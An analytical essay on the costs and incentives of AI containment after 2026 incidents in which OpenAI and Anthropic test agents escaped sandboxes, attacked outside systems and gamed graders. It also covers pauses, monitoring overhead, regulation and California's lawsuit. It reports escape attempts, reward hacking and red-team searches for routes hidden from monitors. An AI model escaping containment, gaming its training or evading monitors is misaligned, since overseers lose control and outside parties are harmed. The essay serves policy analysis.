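Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under the version that took effect that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

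Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a set of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Missing a goal could embarrass the company, but a goal constrains it less than a promise to stop.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

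The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends its precautions to the whole industry. In it, Google warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

If every developer had Anthropic's clause, a close race would release all of them from the promise to pause. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If they all had Google's clause, each could wait indefinitely for the others to act first. OpenAI's clause would limit the harm, because two firms can't both use a clause that requires each to stay safer than the other.

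None of these clauses prevents a company from slowing down alone, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had attacked outside systems during tests meant to be offline.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI gave a second reason for caution in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires stronger safeguards even during development.

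On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

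OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research as it moved work into more strongly isolated environments. Some work on Astra had not yet moved when the company made its announcement.

The company also extended its monitoring. It had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, leaving some other runs with tools unmonitored. In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and can alert staff.

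OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. Leike suggested that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The 20% estimate applies to research and internal work, where there are no customers to lose. But OpenAI also monitors every task in which customers use Astra with tools, at what the system card calls "significant compute cost". Without knowing how large that cost is or how much of it customers pay, we can't tell from this example whether Leike's threshold is right. Still, a leading developer has added a noticeable running cost to its main product.

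#### The September escape

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through an error in the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but OpenAI says they found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company says it has since reserved substantial compute for such attacks, so part of the cost of the pause has become permanent.

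During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", thorough, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for AI and admits that it would be difficult to match the rigor of those fields.

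OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This probably cost the company more than an 11-day pause, because it had already paid for much of the model's development.

#### What had changed by late November

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but kept its frontier training off the live internet. The company will restore broader access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that it has not specified what those safeguards would be.

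On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI says its safety cases slow releases but let it proceed with more confidence. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. When close rivals both accept a restriction, each loses less by keeping it. But one company's restrictions may be stricter than the other's, and no agreement stops either company from dropping its own.

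### Anthropic's spending before and after

Anthropic made its largest known staff transfer before it knew about any of the incidents. In early April 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

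The main concern was that Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. The company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. But it concedes that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

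A company that considered only its own losses would also have protected its model weights before its tests. Anthropic does not describe its priorities this way, and it may simply have assumed that its partner had secured the tests.

Anthropic had also slowed training before the summer. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model was learning to game its graders. In April it stopped changing its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on, and used those environments again only after repairing them.

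After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the suspended training had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review.

Before restarting, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to confirm that each exercise has a solution. They also have to let the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Each of these steps takes time a tester could spend on the evaluation itself.

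### Applying the adoption test to the two-week pause

Neither company has published enough figures to calculate what it spent. A rough estimate for OpenAI's August pause can start from Astra's training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The other figures in the estimate are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
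|---|---|---|
| Idle processors | 100,000 GPUs unused for 14 days at $2.40 an hour | $81 million |
| Engineers | 200 people for two weeks, at $400,000 each a year | $3 million |
| Delayed sales | A model that adds $2.5 billion a year in profit arrives 14 days late | $96 million |
| **Total** | | **$180 million** |

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a serious accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $3 billion. The pause would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of such an accident by at least 18 percentage points, or 4.5 points if the firm also counted other people's losses. This assumes that the protection lasts a year and that no customer leaves permanently because of the delay.

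The processor part of the estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI paused only some of its training and could have used the processors for other work. If half of them stayed in use, the total would fall to about $140 million and the firm would need a reduction of 14 points.

OpenAI paused anyway. It may have expected a second accident to cost it far more than $1 billion, for instance if it led a government to intervene, or it may have considered harm to others. It also had reason to think the risk was high. In tests that simulated a hacking benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time.

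Permanent measures can cost more than a pause. If OpenAI's monitoring covers $1 billion of computing a year, an overhead of 20% adds $200 million a year, more than the estimated cost of the two-week pause. A developer that wanted to save money quietly would probably cut back the monitoring, because outsiders would find that harder to notice than a resumed training run.

### What happened to sales

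The incidents did not visibly stop either company's growth. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but revenue still rose by 45%. OpenAI released Astra to its first customers on 3 September. During the 11-day pause, it added sections to Astra's system card on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on Dots, its always-on agents. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

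A company can keep selling finished models while it pauses training, and loses business only later, when its next model arrives late. Sales in the autumn of 2026 therefore can't show how much business the pauses will lose. They do suggest that customers did not leave in large numbers over the accidents. This is some evidence against the view that the market punishes unsafe developers, at least when the victims are not the developer's customers.

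OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to inconvenience customers more directly, warning that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. When a check interrupts work, ChatGPT users may have to review the paused action, while a task that another company's software started through the API stops. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It accepted these losses but promised to reduce them by adjusting the safeguards and expanding access.

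### Competition or ordinary mistakes

The failures may have happened because competition led the companies to spend too little on containment, or because their staff made ordinary mistakes with systems that nobody had much experience running.

Anthropic's four incidents appear to be ordinary mistakes. All of them happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had accidentally left the internet connection open. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it believes none would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Because Anthropic meant to isolate the tests, it had already accepted most of the cost of isolation.

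The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The company already had the classifiers, so developing new ones was not the obstacle. The UK institute, which has no commercial rivals, also left a test exposed.

But the open connections explain only how the agents got out. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each evaluation. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office criticises the company because the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

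Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. A wider search covered roughly 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. If Anthropic could afford this after the incidents, it could probably have afforded a smaller regular check before them.

Anthropic's training environments provide better evidence for the competition view. By spring 2026, the company was producing them faster than it could vet them, and its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities to cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training.

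Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real incidents. If competition had led the company to rush them, it would have affected the models' behaviour as well as the security around them. The link between the environments and the incidents is uncertain, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the way Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was on the real internet. This kind of reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined.

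The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, a reorganisation in July is unlikely to have caused an escape in the same month. It would be better evidence of the company's later priorities.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries, and Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate that pace. Both suggest that the companies feel pressure from rivals. They are weaker evidence about what caused the July failures, because a company may prefer to blame an industry-wide race rather than its own management.

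Inexperience is a better explanation than competition for the precautions that the companies skipped, because competition gives a firm little reason to leave out a precaution that takes minutes. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents told the model which systems it was allowed to attack, and nobody had properly checked that the connection was closed.

Monitoring every run and reviewing every training environment take much more computing or staff time, and both companies had left gaps there. Pressure to move quickly is a plausible reason, though the extra computing and staff time might also have deterred a company without rivals. OpenAI's September escape happened after it had accepted long delays and tightened its network but missed one configuration error.

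## How rules, lawsuits and shared tools change the price

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their isolation after accidents in 2026, but either company could loosen it again if a rival pulled ahead. Governments, courts and public funders can discourage this by making it more expensive to skip a precaution or by paying part of what the precaution costs.

### Rules that bind every rival

Some people think developers will reliably accept expensive precautions only if their rivals have to accept them too. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slowed down alone reduced risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena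 on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also says it wants to advance industry-wide safety standards, though it said so while defending itself against a lawsuit.

A company can have a selfish reason to want regulation. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each gains $10 million if both adopt a precaution, but a firm that skips it while its rival adopts it gains $30 million. A fine of more than $20 million for skipping would make adoption the better choice whatever the rival did, so both firms would adopt and neither would pay the fine. But if the regulator caught only one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. Detection is a serious problem for containment rules because an outsider cannot easily see how a developer has set up its training machines.

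Opponents argue that mandates protect large companies or slow useful work. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that President Trump asked technology executives to "self-police" and considers this the best balance between progress and safety. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposed a coordinated slowdown, saying that laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down and that developers already face enormous liability if their models do damage. Nvidia sells processors to these developers, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

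The earlier comparison of two research budgets supports part of the objection. A restricted network used 13% of the small group's budget but 7% of the large developer's. If a law also required an outside audit costing $500,000, the audit would use up 45% of the small group's $1.12 million and 0.3% of the large developer's $170 million. A small company with a very capable model can cause a large accident, so an exemption based on what the model can do would fit the danger better than one based on the organisation's size.

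### Official guidance on containment

The US practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are voluntary and apply to "super intelligence", now the US government's official term for AI. Besides the single-use machines and restricted networks described earlier, the agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run or evaluation. Work should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. This makes the practice much cheaper for a developer that repeats similar experiments.

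The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors. An operator that expected this would use more than one layer of defence, whereas Anthropic largely relied on a single layer.

A developer that ignores the practices faces no direct penalty, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and others to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. They also expect the agencies' definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Guidance can therefore affect both sides of the adoption test. It lowers development cost, because a team can start from a published design, and it may increase what a developer has to pay after an accident if it ignored the advice.

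The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent do not count. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It also objects that the agencies wrote mainly for laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The agencies do ask operators to notify those parties and share timelines with them, but they do little to help the parties protect themselves beforehand.

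Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, give it credentials that they can quickly revoke, and practise emergency shutdowns. Most of this takes staff time rather than new hardware. The guidance also covers organisations that test agents for their own cyber defence, many of which will never train a model. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

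### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. A code of practice gives them one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may prove compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026. Enforcement can include demanding access to a model or recalling it.

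**Filtering.** The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code lists filtering training data among eight examples of safety measures but does not require it. The chapter gives the example of filtering out data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A developer could monitor requests and answers instead.

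The measures a developer chooses must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. This favours filtering training data for open-weight models, though filtering may not be enough. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

**Isolation.** Companies that sign the code agree to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of their systems, for example by running it in a sandbox. They may use another method if it achieves the same result. Like RAND's security levels, these duties mainly address theft and unauthorised release, so a developer could meet them and still leave a test agent connected to the internet.

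Other parts of the code address that danger more directly by requiring a developer to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control while developing a model, and to continue only if it judges them acceptable. The law therefore applies to research before release, but the developer sets the criteria for an acceptable risk. The full assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office need to be ready only when the model goes on sale.

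**Delay.** Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If an evaluation delayed a model that would add $2.5 billion a year in profit, those four weeks would cost about $190 million. A developer that evaluated the model during the last stage of training would lose much less. Rivals with comparable models would also need time for evaluation, so fewer customers would leave during the delay.

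The lead drafters expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and the code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. A model is also exempt from the security duties if an open-weight model is already more capable. A university group studying small downloaded models would therefore avoid most of the burden.

This protection may weaken as training uses more computing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the highest-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafting leaders warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold. If the Commission does not, the objection that rules entrench large firms will become stronger. The drafting leaders also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, because a rule deters weakly if too few people can check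 compliance.

### Audits and outside assessors

The EU code normally requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model before release. In the United States, some legislators have proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). A separate Senate bill would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it accepts third-party oversight. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, while a statute could also bind all of its competitors.

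Developers have also voluntarily promised audits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, Forbes reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter regulation, but no fine.

In November OpenAI cited the accord when it named its first four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

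- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training.

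OpenAI says assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This lets them see research that customers and most regulators can't. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the accord gives them no enforceable right to all the access they think they need. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish its findings.

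The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes more independent assessors for a separate federal programme. It favours federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from the developers they assess because their agreements restrict outside work. It accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

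That proposal responds to a June 2026 executive order on testing models for dangerous hacking ability. Under the order, the director of the NSA helps set a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that no outsider could catch errors. Government assessors may be free of commercial pressure, but someone still needs to check their work.

NIST already tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed them in May and that NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Taxpayers bear part of the cost of these tests. But the tests measure what a model can do, so a developer can train a model in a badly isolated facility and still have it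 tested thoroughly in a government one.

Outside access also adds to the developer's security costs. Someone who can inspect a model's internal workings could leak or steal it, so the developer has to protect the assessors' workspace too.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters reported that this was the first state lawsuit over the summer's cyberattacks. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him attributing the Hugging Face attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He calls the attack entirely foreseeable. No court has ruled on these allegations.

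California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

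The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. In its complaint, California says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling. The company says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

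Pusateri's point about other laboratories could support either side. On Bonta's account, we would expect similar failures across the industry if competition made every developer cut the same corners. But similar failures would also be likely if every developer had honestly underestimated its models.

#### What the state is asking for

California wants the court to order safer testing and development, make OpenAI give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

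80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

That is a tiny fraction of the $180 million estimated earlier for OpenAI's two-week pause. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million consumers and counted each as a violation, the penalties would reach $5 billion. So whether the penalties would deter other developers depends largely on how the court counts violations.

The other remedies do not depend on this count. A court order to isolate tests would bind the company whether or not it had calculated that isolation was worth the cost. Having to give up profits would make skipping a precaution less rewarding, but this remedy may be hard to apply to research because the court would have to decide how much of a model's later profit came from unsafe testing.

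Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side would have to hand over evidence. That evidence might include OpenAI's internal cost estimates from before July, but the public may never see them if the parties settle.

Lawsuits can also create bad incentives. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on a difference between what it promised and what it did, and a cautious rival could reduce any such difference of its own by promising less. Other developers may report fewer incidents after seeing a state use a company's own reports against it. To avoid this, the EU code specifies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

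Bonta says developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. If the court agrees, the case will affect research directly. Only OpenAI would have to obey the court's orders, but rivals might become more careful to avoid being sued.

### Tools that developers can share

Sandboxes and sets of test questions are expensive to make. A developer that publishes one pays the whole cost, while its rivals can copy it cheaply and get much of the benefit, so companies have too little reason to publish. Public bodies and non-profits can provide some of the missing tools, and the EU code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

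Besides its sandboxing toolkit and SandboxEscapeBench, the government-funded AISI has released Inspect, a testing framework, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling AI systems that may not behave as intended.

**Filters and datasets.** The WMDP tests and papers used in *Deep Ignorance* cost more than $200,000 to produce. If 20 research teams shared them, the cost would be about $10,000 per team. Publishing a filter also saves other teams labour, but an attacker can use its list of banned terms to learn which knowledge the model lacks. A funder could publish the software that applies the list and share the full list only with developers it trusts.

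AISI's Alignment Project has raised £27 million from several partners and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Britain has also paid for Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 processors. If these are comparable to those Tice and colleagues used, the whole machine could supply the 20,000 processor-hours needed for one of their models in under four hours. Public computers like this could run filtering experiments that small groups cannot afford. A grant for a particular safety experiment also avoids some of the risk of the general compute subsidies that Jensen and colleagues modelled.

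**Shared test ranges.** In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data developers never see and so cannot train on, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers could also split the cost of expert labour by sharing a test range. If six developers each tested three models on a range like Zero Energy before it became too easy, the cost per model would fall from the earlier estimate of $150,000 to $25,000.

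#### One flaw, many users

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests from one outside supplier. ITPro has named the testing company Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. When several developers use the same supplier, one mistake by that supplier can expose all of them.

Suppose ten developers each build their own sandbox, and each sandbox has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. The chance that at least one developer has a flaw is 40%, but there is almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one sandbox with the same 5% chance, all ten are exposed whenever it has a flaw. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.5 a year in both cases.

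Sharing reduces that number if more people review the common sandbox. If their checks lower its chance of a flaw to 2%, the expected number falls to 0.2, and one repair can protect everybody. But a single failure becomes much larger. Published code may also end up in a model's training data, and the model can learn from it how its future sandbox works. Developers can limit both problems by adding a second barrier from a different supplier, but this uses up some of their savings.

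### What each instrument changes

| Instrument | Cost it shifts | Does it reach research before release? |
|---|---|---|
| US and Australian guidance | Lowers design costs and may increase liability for those who ignore it | Yes, but developers can ignore it |
| EU AI Act and its code | Adds a penalty for non-compliance and reduces the advantage of careless rivals | Partly, with the main report due at release |
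| Government testing agreements | Move part of the cost of testing to taxpayers | They reach unreleased models, but not necessarily the developer's own containment |
| White House accord and outside assessors | Put the developer's reputation at risk and use its staff's time | Yes, where the developer grants access |
| California's lawsuit | Could make OpenAI bear more of the harm | Yes, if the court accepts the state's claims, but only after an accident |
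| Shared tools and public funding | Move part of the development cost to taxpayers and donors | Yes |

The firm in the opening example would spend $100 million on a precaution that saves it $50 million. If shared tools halved the $20 million development cost, the total would be $90 million. If instead a common rule cut the lost revenue from $30 million to $10 million, the total would be $80 million. If the courts raised the firm's own loss from an accident from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the precaution would save it $75 million, which is still less than the original $100 million cost.

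With all three changes, the cost falls to $70 million and the saving rises to $75 million, so the firm adopts the precaution. A fine alone could have the same effect if the firm expected to pay more than $50 million for skipping the precaution. More than two-thirds of the remaining cost comes from delay, and a compulsory audit that delayed the release by even a few days could lead the firm to refuse again.
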